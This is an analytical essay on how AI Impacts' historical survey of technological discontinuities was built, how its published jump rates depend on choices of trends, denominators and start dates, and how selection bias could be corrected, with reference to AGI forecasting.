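# How the choice of technology trends determines the estimated frequency of technological jumps

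## What a technological jump is and how the best-known survey counted them

A technological jump is a single advance that improves some measure of a technology far more than its past progress would have led people to expect. The atomic bomb is the usual example. Katja Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Most progress comes in much smaller steps. A few researchers have tried to estimate how often the big ones happen. The main difficulty is that this frequency is a fraction, and nobody has settled what to count in its denominator.

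The fraction of earlier technologies that jumped gives people a starting expectation for a new one, which they can then adjust for whatever makes it different. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studies how artificial intelligence may develop, and it reasoned this way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts first judged that the chance of a large jump in any given technology is quite low. It then examined arguments that AGI is a special case, such as the claim that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm that somebody will find all at once. It found these arguments weak but called the question open. If one step can be worth decades of ordinary progress, a single developer might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and planners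 should prepare for that.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computation, research effort and data. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each model and correct them before the next one, and they need not prepare now for arbitrarily capable systems. The first of its four arguments for this assumption is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard to improve the same measure. It cites AI Impacts' search through past technologies as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws on past gains on AI benchmarks instead. It also treats sudden large improvements as unlikely but possible, and describes the evidence as highly limited.

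### Measuring a jump in years

A *metric* is a quantity on which a technology can improve, such as the longest bridge span in metres. The *trend* on that metric is the best value reached so far, tracked over time. An *area* is a group of related trends that researchers study together. Structure height, for example, is one area with four trends, which are separate because their histories differ somewhat: the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time, and the tallest building ever built.

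A *jump* is progress far above what one would get by extending the trend. AI Impacts calls it a discontinuity and states its size in years. The main page of the group's survey, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), has a small worked example. The last record, set five years ago, stood at 600 units, and the trend has been adding two units a year. A new development now reaches 800. That is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate, and it arrived in five years. The new record is therefore 95 years early, and 95 years is the size of the jump. For a trend that climbs by a fixed amount each year:

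size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly progress − years since the last value
= (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

When growth is exponential, the same reasoning applies to ratios. The size of the jump is the number of years the old growth rate would have needed to multiply the last value up to the new one, minus the years that have passed. Because of this subtraction, a record that stands still for a century and then returns exactly to its old trend in one step does not count as a jump.

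AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years. A *large jump* is at least a hundred years, so the development in the example falls just short of one.

Deciding what the old rate was takes most of the judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they reconsidered at each data point which stretch of the past to use. They calculated the old rate as the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch, rather than fitting a line to all the points. They generally kept the old rate after one surprising advance, but after two in a row they accepted that a faster period had begun and measured later points against that. A point with fewer than two predecessors could not count as a jump because it had no earlier trend to compare with.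 They also excluded the first step from zero, such as a manufacturer building its first scooter, because it would count as infinitely many years of progress without being an interesting change.

Patchy records produce jumps easily, because almost any new point will miss a line drawn through scattered data. The survey therefore labels a jump *robust* only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-formed past trend. Argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, were roughly a thousand years ahead of the past trend in light intensity, but Grace (2020) judged that jump not robust in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the post that announced the survey's results.

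The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimated that it was some 400 years ahead of the trend, using the record of Royal Navy warships as a proxy for ships in general and assuming linear or exponential growth. The warships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, and against a hyperbola the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace explains all this and keeps the ship on the list of large robust jumps, though another researcher might have removed it.

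Because jumps are measured in years of progress, slow trends reach the threshold with much smaller improvements than fast ones. On a trend that grows by one percent a year, a hundred years of progress multiplies the last value by about 2.7. On a trend that doubles every year, ten years of progress multiplies it by about a thousand. A reader who hears "a century of progress at once" therefore can't tell how much better the new technology was.

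AI Impacts measured jumps in years, which does not quite fit how Google DeepMind uses the measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI progress is smooth relative to inputs, and it explicitly allows for progress to speed up over calendar time if research effort accelerates. If a technology's funding suddenly multiplied, the technology could jump relative to calendar time but stay on trend relative to inputs. The frequency of jumps relative to calendar time is therefore only indirect evidence about the frequency of jumps relative to inputs.

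### The survey and its ten events

AI Impacts worked on the survey from at least 2015 to 2019 and published the full results in April 2020. Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the primary authors. They started with developments that people suspected had been abrupt, chose metrics that might reflect each one, and collected historical data, some from existing datasets and some piece by piece from secondary sources. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas (the opening line of Grace's post says 37).

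AI Impacts found 88 jumps in those trends and traced them to 63 *events*. An event is a single development, such as one ship or one bomb, that causes a jump in one or more trends. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Ten events caused those 14 jumps.

| Event | Trends with a large robust jump | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height (three trends) | Over 1,000 years |
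| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size, by displacement and by tonnage | About 400 years in each |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 years |
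| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic, for passengers and for military payloads | Over 100 years; 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
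| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Nuclear weapons have the largest figure in the table. The metric is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the effect of one kilogram of the explosive. On Grace's rounded numbers, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons then reached around 4,500, which is roughly eleven more doublings, or some 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives around 7,000 years, and other reasonable choices of trend still give more than 3,000.

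AI Impacts saw no clear progress in the cost of explosive power. Once the factories existed, early nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT they could replace, while a ton of TNT cost a little over $10,000 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but an event that was thousands of years early on one metric may not have been early at all on cost.

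Smooth progress in one trend can also produce a jump in another. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Grace points out that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at perhaps 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Once aircraft had the range, the speed they had gained in the meantime raised the transatlantic record all at once, to around four times the speed of the best liner. A chart of aircraft speed would have shown no comparable jump in 1919.

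Many trends stayed smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The most noticeable bump, of four years, came in 2008, when faster computers and a strong new program seem to have entered the list together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump in any of three metrics, which included the energy of the particles and the energy available in their collisions. The capacity of long-distance telecommunications also grew steadily. The researchers looked at penicillin because they expected it to cause a jump in some trend, but they found none in American deaths from syphilis, which fell most steeply slightly before the drug was in broad use.

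### A numerator without a denominator

Estimating the frequency of jumps requires a count of all the trends that could have jumped, as well as a count of the jumps. Nobody has listed all technology trends, and it is not obvious how to begin. For cotton gins alone, which remove the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts offers eight possible metrics, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injured workers, and notes that even these are not yet fully specific. Since one can define as many similar trends as one likes, Grace thinks the absolute number of events is more interesting than the absolute number of jumps, which is meaningful only as a fraction of the trends considered.

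In survey statistics, the *population* is everything an estimate is meant to describe, and the *sampling frame* is the list that stands in for it, from which researchers draw cases. Suppose a town council wants to know what share of households keep a dog. The population is every household in the town, and the sampling frame is the register of addresses. The register may miss new flats or list a converted farmhouse twice, but the council's staff can find and correct for such faults because they have a list to check.

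Without the register, the staff might ask residents to name houses where they have heard barking. They would find plenty of dogs and might learn a lot about which households keep them. But the share of dog owners among the houses they visited would be a poor estimate of the share in the whole town.

AI Impacts worked in roughly the second way. The researchers wrote on the survey's main page that they had "not attempted to select arbitrary trends". They had picked trends they thought might contain large jumps, and they offered the result only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise. AI Impacts explains that establishing a frequency within a well-defined class of metrics would have been hard, partly because good data are rarely available.

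*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its low expectation of a jump in AI on how much searching was done. It argues that AI Impacts searched extensively and found several large jumps, so such jumps must be fairly uncommon. This makes some sense, because if people search for years and find ten clear cases, such cases are probably not common. But the argument uses search effort in place of a denominator, and it only works if the search would have found most of the jumps that occurred. When AI Impacts called the general rate "extremely low" in its discussion of AGI, it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years and had not finished searching. The completed survey has 63 events.

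Grace had at first taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that there were few jumps. She gave this less weight after better suggestions arrived and the team found many jumps in places where it was not particularly looking for them. In 2020 she concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common. One question she left for later work is what a more random sample of trends would look like.

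## Reading a published rate: what was divided by what

Until somebody draws a more random sample, anyone who wants a number has to use the rates that AI Impacts published. Five of the seven main rates are percentages, ranging from 53% down to 0.02%, although all five come from the same 38 trends. They differ so much because the thing counted and the total it is divided by are not the same for every rate.

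### Seven rates from one survey

| Rate | What was counted | What it was divided by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 20 trends with a jump of any kind | 38 trends | What share of trends jumped at some point in the period studied? |
| 32% | 12 trends with a large robust jump | 38 trends | What share had a jump that was both very big and clear? |
| 0.37 per trend | 14 large robust jumps | 38 trends | How many such jumps did a trend have on average? |
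| 0.001 per year | Each trend's large robust jumps | That trend's own years; the results are then averaged | How often did a typical trend have such a jump? |
| About 0.02% per year | Jumps, of a kind the page does not specify | The years of all trends added together | How many jumps were there per year of record? |
| 1.4% | New data points that were large robust jumps | All new data points | How often was a new entry in the record such a jump? |
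| 14% | Progress made in large robust jumps | All progress in a trend | How much of the improvement came in such jumps? |

Neither the 53% nor the 32% is a rate per unit of time. AI Impacts describes the 32% as bearing on whether a trend has a large robust jump "somewhere in a chunk of its history", and the chunks differ greatly in length. The record for structure height covers about 12,000 years, while the record for image recognition covers three yearly competitions, from 2010 to 2012. A data point can count as a jump only if two others come before it, so only the 2012 result could have counted. Both records count equally toward the 32%. Following the short records for longer could only have raised that share or left it unchanged.

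The 0.37 is the average number of large robust jumps per trend (14 ÷ 38), not the probability that a trend has one. Two trends, the speed of messages and the speed of military payloads across the Atlantic, had two such jumps each, so the 14 jumps came from 12 trends. For jumps of every kind, the same calculation gives 88 ÷ 38, or 2.3 per trend, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

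That average also covers kinds of metric with very different numbers of jumps. AI Impacts classed 16 of the 38 metrics as "product features", meaning desirable characteristics of usable goods that are not the main point of making them, such as the size of a ship. These metrics had 73 of the 88 jumps, and 13 of the 16 had at least one. Six other metrics that were closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, had two jumps in total. A survey with the same methods but fewer ships and towers would probably have reported a much lower average than 2.3.

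The numerators depend on judgement too. AI Impacts found 19 of its 88 jumps in two trends, the tonnage and the displacement of Royal Navy warships. If one extends the past record as a hyperbola, all 19 disappear and the two jumps of the *Great Eastern* no longer count as large. The 53% would then fall to 47% (18 of 38) and the 32% to 26% (10 of 38).

The 1.4% depends on how many entries each trend's record contains. The explosives record had only five entries before the first nuclear weapons, so the bomb was one entry in six. The record for carrying passengers across the Atlantic had more than sixty entries before the flight of 1919. Each trend had one large robust jump, but that jump is more than ten times as large a share of the entries for explosives. Adding every minor improvement in gunpowder to the record would lower the percentage without changing anything about the bomb.

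Unlike the other rates, the share of progress measures how much of the improvement came from jumps. Grace reports it next to the yearly rate in her summary. Large robust jumps happened in about 0.1% of years, but a given piece of progress had around a 14% chance of coming from such a jump. Rare jumps can therefore account for a good deal of the improvement, and the 14% may be the more useful number for somebody who cares about where a technology ends up.

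It also depends on the scale. AI Impacts gives 14% for progress in ordinary units and 16% for progress in logarithms, where each doubling counts the same. The two averages are close, but the two figures for a single trend can differ widely. On Grace's rounded figures for explosives, the step to nuclear weapons is over 99.9% of the progress in ordinary units and about 85% in logarithms. For structures, the logarithmic share is larger. The Pyramid of Djoser raised the record from 13 metres to 62.5, which is 6% of the climb from the earliest 5-metre structures to the 830-metre Burj Khalifa in ordinary units and 31% in logarithms.

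### Averaging the ratios or pooling the years

The survey gives two yearly rates, 0.001 (0.1%) and about 0.02%, so the first is about five times the second. In a footnote that partly explains the difference, AI Impacts says that the 0.001 is an average of the trends' own ratios. Each ratio is a trend's number of jumps divided by its number of years. The alternative is to pool the trends, dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years, or *trend-years*.

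average of ratios = (j₁/y₁ + j₂/y₂ + … + jₙ/yₙ) ÷ n
pooled rate = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) ÷ (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Here j is the number of jumps in a trend, y is the number of years in its record, and n is the number of trends.

Suppose there are only two trends. Trend A has one jump in 100 years, which is 1% a year. Trend B has one jump in 9,000 years, which is about 0.011% a year. Averaging the two ratios gives about 0.5% a year. Pooling the jumps and years gives two jumps in 9,100 trend-years, or about 0.02% a year. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of 23 on the same data.

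Both calculations are valid. The average of ratios weights every trend equally, however short its record. It gives the probability of finding a jump in a year chosen by picking a trend at random, then picking a year at random from that trend's record. The pooled rate weights every year equally, so trend B, with 99% of the years, almost entirely determines the result.

Short records can dominate an average of ratios in the same way. The record for the highest superconducting temperature starts in 1911, and AI Impacts followed it for about eighty years. It had one large robust jump in that time, a rate of about 1.2% a year, which is twelve times the published average of 0.001. Even when averaged over 38 trends, this trend contributes about a third of the published figure.

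### What the 0.02% counts

Averaging explains only part of the gap between the two published figures, because they probably count different jumps. AI Impacts specifies "large robust discontinuities" for the 0.001 figure, but describes the 0.02% only as "discontinuities/year" across all years of any metric considered.

The lengths of the records suggest that the 0.02% counts all 88 jumps. Together, the 38 records cover roughly 400,000 trend-years. Dividing 88 by 400,000 gives 0.022%, which rounds to the published figure. Counting only the 14 large robust jumps would give 0.0035%.

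About 350,000 of those trend-years belong to one trend, the greatest altitude reached by man-made means, which starts with a height of 25 metres in about 350,000 BC. If the researchers left out that prehistory, about 55,000 trend-years would remain, and the 14 large robust jumps would give a rate of about 0.025% a year. That is also close to 0.02%, so although the wording and the arithmetic make it more likely that the published rate counts all 88 jumps, it could count only those 14.

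If the 0.02% does count all 88, the fair comparison for large robust jumps is between the averaged rate of 0.1% and the pooled rate of 0.0035%, which differ by a factor of nearly thirty. If the yearly chance is constant, the averaged rate implies about a 10% chance of such a jump per century, and the pooled rate implies about 0.35%.

### How the starting date changes the rate

AI Impacts warns that the 0.02% depends heavily on how often one includes thousands of years with poor data at the start of a record. In the altitude trend, for example, all six jumps came after the first balloons of 1783. If the record began in that year, the first two jumps, both by balloons, would disappear, because the survey measured them against the slow progress of the preceding two thousand years. But the survey's remaining 86 jumps would be spread over only about 55,000 trend-years, raising the pooled rate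 from 0.02% to about 0.16%.

Structure height has a similar problem on a smaller scale. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018) lists six jumps in the height of the tallest structure ever built, from the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC to a television mast in North Dakota in 1963. The record begins around 10,000 BC with a structure 5 metres high. Six jumps in about 12,000 years is a rate of 0.05% a year.

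If the record began instead with Lincoln Cathedral, which surpassed the pyramids in height in 1311, both early pyramids would drop out of the count. The Washington Monument would too, because it would have only one predecessor. That would leave the Eiffel Tower, the Empire State Building and the mast. Three jumps in about 700 years is 0.43% a year, more than eight times the earlier rate. But the rate of large robust jumps would fall from one in 12,000 years to zero, because the only one in this trend was the Pyramid of Djoser.

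The millennia before the pyramids hardly count as years of observation. In the data Grace used, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and there are only three entries before Djoser. Under the survey's rules, the first two could not have counted as jumps, so only one entry in all that time could. AI Impacts accepts that its early records are presumably incomplete, but thinks the large early jumps probably don't depend on exactly which structures are missing. That is a reasonable defence of the numerator, but the denominator still includes thousands of years in which a jump could have happened without appearing in the data.

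The way the researchers collected data adds to the problem. AI Impacts (2019) explains that when they compiled a record themselves, they searched until they had found most of the readily available data or had at least covered the periods relevant to a possible jump. This is a sensible way to measure a suspected jump, but for a yearly rate, the years without jumps matter as much as the years with them.

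The four height records show how the start date affects the rate, without any hypothetical dates. The record for the tallest building, as opposed to the tallest structure, begins in 1221. It has five jumps, fewer than any of the three structure records, but its rate is 0.6% a year because it covers less than 800 years. Across all four records, the average of ratios is 0.2% a year and the pooled rate is 0.07%.

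Counting only a period with decent records limits the influence of prehistory. Eleven of the 14 large robust jumps came after 1800. Even if all 38 records had run without a break from 1800 to 2019, they would contain only about 8,300 trend-years, so the pooled rate for that period is at least 0.13% a year. Most of the records are much shorter, so the real rate is probably about twice as high. The trends were still chosen because they looked abrupt, but this rate describes the modern world better than one that includes prehistory.

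A single yearly rate may mislead even within the modern period. Grace found that most jumps came after 1800 and suggests that better data or faster progress might explain this. But the rate did not obviously keep rising. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust jump, large or small, happened by 1960.

### Rates among trends that have already jumped

AI Impacts gives several of its rates twice, once for all trends and once for trends that had at least one large robust jump:

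| Measure, for large robust jumps | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per year, averaged over trends | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

The right-hand column has to be higher because it leaves out the trends that scored zero. For an average of ratios, leaving them out doesn't change the sum of the ratios, only the number of trends it is divided by. Since 12 of the 38 trends scored above zero, the yearly rate should be about three times as high. The published figures appear to differ by a factor of two only because each is rounded to a single digit.

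The 0.002 rate includes the jump that put each trend in the group, so it can't be used as the yearly chance that a technology that has already jumped will jump again. Even if superconductors never jumped again, they would still enter the calculation at more than 1% a year. An estimate of the chance of a repeat would have to count only the years and jumps after the first jump.

In the survey, two of the 12 trends with a large robust jump had another (17%). AI Impacts also gives a figure of 20%, which covers only the trends it had searched well enough to find a second. If we count jumps of any size and quality, 14 of the 20 trends that jumped did so more than once (70%). Many of those jumps were small departures from unclear trends, though, so the 70% partly reflects persistent noise in the data.

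### Changes between editions

The totals also changed while the survey was under way. An earlier edition of its summary reported 68 jumps, 37 of them large, while the April 2020 edition reported 88, 39 of them large. The number of trends with at least one jump rose from 17 to 20, and the number with a large one from 13 to 15. A rate based on large jumps therefore depends less on the edition than one based on all jumps. The totals seem to have settled since then, as the wiki version of the page, AI Impacts (2015), last updated in March 2021, still has 88 and 39.

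Grace's post gives 37 trends in its opening and 38 in its summary, but this makes almost no difference, since 12 of 37 and 12 of 38 both round to 32%. A discrepancy in the naval data matters slightly more. The main page reports six jumps in warship displacement, while Grace's post reports eight, and the total of 88 is correct only with eight.

Grace had corrected so many errors of this kind that she assumed others remained, but she would have been surprised if the list of large robust events among these trends gained or lost more than three entries. The list has ten events, so the numerator alone is uncertain by up to 30%.

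### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

Rates easily lose their units when people compare them. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, for example, looks at 50 technologies and finds 12 with a "big" jump. Its author sets this beside the 32% from AI Impacts and assumes that a third of the 12 would turn out to be large and robust on closer study. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. Anyone who meets such a comparison, or a single rate without its context, can ask:

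- What counts as a jump? AI Impacts has a threshold in years and a separate judgement about clarity, and "big" need not match either. The assumption about a third is an attempt to bridge that difference.
- What is in the denominator? The 8% is a share of technologies and the 32% is a share of trends. One technology can have many trends, so the two figures would not have to agree even if both were perfectly accurate.
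- How long did somebody watch each case? A share of technologies or trends means little without this, because a longer record has more chances to contain a jump.
- If the rate is per year, did the researchers average the ratios or pool the years, and when does each record begin?
- Does the rate cover every case studied, or only those that had already jumped?
- Which edition does it come from, and did anyone recalculate the percentages when the totals changed?
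- How did the cases get into the study? If people put them forward because they looked abrupt, the arithmetic alone cannot show by how much the rate is too high.

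## Correcting for trends chosen because a jump was suspected

AI Impacts calculated its rates from 38 trends that its researchers picked largely because they suspected a jump. A simple formula can correct for this if we know how much more likely a trend with a jump was to enter the survey than a trend without one. Nobody has measured that ratio, but the formula shows how large it would have to be for jumps to be rare.

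### How a trend got into the survey

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. Many came from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts and a bounty on the group's website. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs and noting what the graphs were about. They came across more while investigating earlier suggestions.

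The bounty favoured jumps because entrants needed a suspected one, preferably with data. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they had to describe an example in a paragraph and support it with sources, ideally including measurements over time. A machine known to have improved steadily, even for two centuries, did not qualify.

The researchers took the suggestions one by one and looked for data on related metrics. AI Impacts gives the imaginary example of a tip that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The researchers might look up the strength of hooks over time, but also yearly spending on hooks and the number of fish one hook could catch, since a stronger hook could affect these too. They chose areas and metrics partly by how likely a jump seemed and partly by how easily they could get clear data, and they avoided metrics that would jump for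 uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They often started on a metric and then abandoned or postponed it, and around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

AI Impacts followed no formal procedure in any of this and expected the result to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The process works like a funnel with five stages:

| Stage | What a case needed to get there | How many got there |
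|---|---|---|
| All technologies | Nothing | Unknown |
| Candidates | Somebody thought it might have jumped | About 90 suggestions |
| Strong candidates | It still looked worth studying after a first look, and the researchers could find data | 38 trends in about 21 areas |
| Jumps | At least one advance was more than ten years early | 20 trends |
| Large robust jumps | At least one advance was a hundred years early or more and clearly broke the trend | 12 trends |

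The 32% is the share of strong candidates that reached the last stage. Estimating how often technologies in general have large robust jumps also requires figures for the first two steps, which the survey doesn't have.

### The inclusion ratio

Suppose 100 trends in a population of 1,000 have jumped. Researchers looking for jumps collect 10% of the trends that jumped and 2% of those that did not, so their sample contains 10 trends with jumps and 18 without. About 36% of the trends in their sample jumped, compared with 10% in the population.

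The *inclusion ratio*, r, is the probability that a trend with a jump entered the sample divided by the probability that a trend without one did. Here it is 10% ÷ 2%, or 5. The correction is easiest to see in odds. The odds that a trend jumped are 1 to 9 in the population (100 to 900) and 5 to 9 in the sample (10 to 18), exactly five times as high.

This works for any numbers. If the population has N trends, of which a share p jumped, and the chance of entering the sample is a for trends that jumped and b for the rest, then:

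trends in the sample that jumped = N × p × a
trends in the sample that did not = N × (1 − p) × b
sample odds = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (a ÷ b) = population odds × r

For large robust jumps, the odds in AI Impacts' sample are 12 to 26. Dividing them by r and turning the result back into a share gives:

p = 12 ÷ (12 + 26r)

For jumps of any kind, 20 and 18 take the place of 12 and 26.

| Inclusion ratio r | Share of all trends with a large robust jump | Share of all trends with any jump |
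|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 32% | 53% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 18% |
| 10 | 4% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 2% |

The value of r may differ between the two columns. People who suggest jumps have usually noticed something dramatic, so r is probably higher for large robust jumps than for small ones that people find only by calculation.

The effects of selection at different stages multiply. If a trend that jumped was three times as likely to be suggested as one that didn't, and then twice as likely to be chosen by the researchers, r would be 6 and the share of trends with a large robust jump would be about 7%. The preference for easily available data could raise or lower r, depending on whether people keep better records of technologies that jump or of those that improve steadily.

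Not knowing r matters much more than the small sample. If the 38 trends were independent random draws, the usual 95% interval around the 32% would run from 19% to 47%. At r = 5, the corrected interval would be about 4.5% to 15%, with the upper end a little over three times the lower. Raising r from 2 to 50 lowers the corrected estimate by a factor of twenty.

### Why the sample cannot reveal r

A sample of 12 trends that jumped and 26 that did not is what one would expect if 19% of all trends had jumped and r were 2, or if 4% had jumped and r were 10. Studying another hundred trends from the same sources would reduce the chance error but would not help tell these two possibilities apart.

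Case-control studies in epidemiology have the same limitation. Researchers might recruit 200 people with a disease and 200 without it, then ask everyone whether they smoked. Half the participants are ill only because the researchers chose those numbers, so the study can't show how common the disease is in the public. It can still show whether the disease is associated with smoking. Ill people are overrepresented to the same degree among smokers and non-smokers, so the excess cancels when the researchers divide one group's odds of disease by the other's.

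AI Impacts' survey can be used in this way too. Its odds of a jump of some kind are 13 to 3 for product features, such as the size of a ship, and 7 to 15 for the other metrics, so they are about nine times as high for product features. That ratio would also hold in the whole population if r, whatever its value, is the same for both kinds of metric. Grace warns that r may differ, because people may be better at recognising jumps in some kinds of trend than in others. If r were nine times as high for product features, the two kinds could be equally prone to jumps.

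Geneticists faced a more closely related problem and found a way to correct for it. Suppose two healthy parents both carry a recessive disorder, so that each of their children has a one in four chance of being ill. Doctors find such families through an ill child, so they miss those in which no child is ill. Out of 16 typical families with two children, nine have no ill child, six have one and one has two. The seven families that doctors can find have 14 children, of whom eight are ill. That is 57%, more than twice the true risk of 25%.

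This problem is called ascertainment bias, and historians usually credit the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg with explaining it first. The statistician R. A. Fisher took it up in *The effect of methods of ascertainment upon the estimation of frequencies*, which appears under 1934 in Wellcome Collection's *Genetics* listing. Geneticists can correct the 57% if they know how families came to their attention. If every ill child has the same small chance of bringing the family to a doctor, the family with two ill children is twice as likely to turn up, so it counts double. The geneticist leaves out the child who brought the family in and counts only the brothers and sisters. Six of them are healthy and two are ill, which gives the correct 25%.

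One could try this with technologies by not counting the jump that led someone to suggest a trend. That would require recording which jump, if any, brought each trend into the survey. The result would also be harder to interpret, because some trends are surely more prone to jumps than others, whereas all children of two carriers face the same risk. People would tend to suggest the more jump-prone trends, so the remaining jumps would still give too high a rate for trends in general, though the error should be smaller.

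### Jumps that nobody was looking for

Many of the suggested technologies did not turn out to be large jumps. Grace writes that someone suggested breech-loading rifles, but that other guns of the period seem to have fired about as fast. AlexNet, a program that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is reputed to have transformed the cotton industry, and AI Impacts' best guess is that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, although the researchers may just not know about the machines that came before them.

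So many suspected jumps could turn out not to be jumps because jumps are rare (a low p in the formula) or because people are bad at guessing where they are (a low r). As unexpected jumps turned up, Grace moved from the first explanation towards the second, and she concluded that the team's efforts to seek jumps out "just weren't very effective". If searching for jumps hardly improved the chance of finding one, r is close to 1 and the share of all trends with a large robust jump may not be far below 32%.

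So the better someone thinks AI Impacts was at finding jumps, the higher they should estimate r to be, and the further below AI Impacts' figure of 32% they should put the rate of jumps.

However, the unexpected jumps are weaker evidence than they sound. Grace also says that the team's more systematic methods turned up many cases that do not look remarkable to the naked eye, and she classed these as not robust. Only 20 of the 88 jumps are robust, and she does not say how many of those 20 were unexpected, which we would need to know to judge r for large robust jumps.

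AI Impacts published a spreadsheet with its jumps and Grace's judgement of whether each was a clear break from the trend. Somebody with access to the researchers' notes may still be able to add a column recording whether anyone had suspected a jump in that trend before the data were collected. Suppose 10 of 24 suspected trends had a large robust jump, compared with 2 of 14 incidental ones. The shares would be 42% and 14%, and the odds of such a jump would be about four times as high for suspected trends.

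In that case 14% would be a better estimate for trends in general than 32%, but still a poor one. It rests on only two cases out of 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 40%. It would also probably be too high, because incidental trends are related to suspected ones. For example, a researcher might look up how many fish a hook can catch because somebody mentioned the strength of hooks. If the strength of hooks really did jump, the jump may show up in both trends.

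Measuring a random ten of the fifty leftover suggestions would show whether the researchers had picked the most promising ones first. It could not show how much more likely trends with jumps were to be suggested, because somebody had suspected a jump in all fifty.

### Whether 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. Choosing trends because a jump was suspected does push the 32% figure up, but other features of the survey push it down, so the figure is an upper bound only if the upward bias is larger.

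The share of trends that jumped could be too low, and AI Impacts notes that short records are one reason. It followed chess programs for 34 years and one measure of optical fibre for only 25, from 1975 to 2000. Suppose the chance of a large robust jump is a constant 0.13% a year, the minimum pooled rate for the period since 1800. A 25-year record would then have about a 3% chance of containing such a jump, and a 200-year record about a 23% chance. The share can therefore be an upper bound only for a stated length of history.

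Seven of the trends had little chance of showing a jump. Grace says data for them were mostly too hard to find, so the researchers largely just checked whether one particular advance could have been a jump. None of the seven counted as having one. Without them, 12 of the remaining 31 trends (39%) had a large robust jump.

Requiring jumps to be robust also lowers the figure. It removes poorly recorded real jumps as well as false ones. For example, the real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the printing press was invented. But it had apparently dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, and Grace thought the data too uncertain to conclude much. The requirement reduces the number of large jumps from 39 to 14, but the number of trends with at least one large jump falls only from 15 to 12, or from 39% to 32% of trends.

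One can add missed jumps to the formula. Let d be the chance that the survey registers a large robust jump in a trend that really had one, and let s be the share of trends in the survey that registered one, here 12 ÷ 38. If there are no false alarms:

p = s ÷ [r × d − s × (r − 1)]

When d is 1, this gives the same answers as before. If the survey missed half the trends that jumped, so that d is 0.5, the population share would be 15% at r = 10 and 26% at r = 5. At r = 2 it would be 46%, well above the supposed upper bound of 32%. With half the cases missing, 32% is an upper bound only if r is more than about 3.7.

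The survey probably did not miss half of the jumps that people suspected, because the researchers deliberately covered the period around them. It is more likely to have missed jumps at other times, or in trends that were hard to measure. I am therefore fairly comfortable treating 32% as an upper bound for records like those in the survey, but much less comfortable doing so for a technology's entire history.

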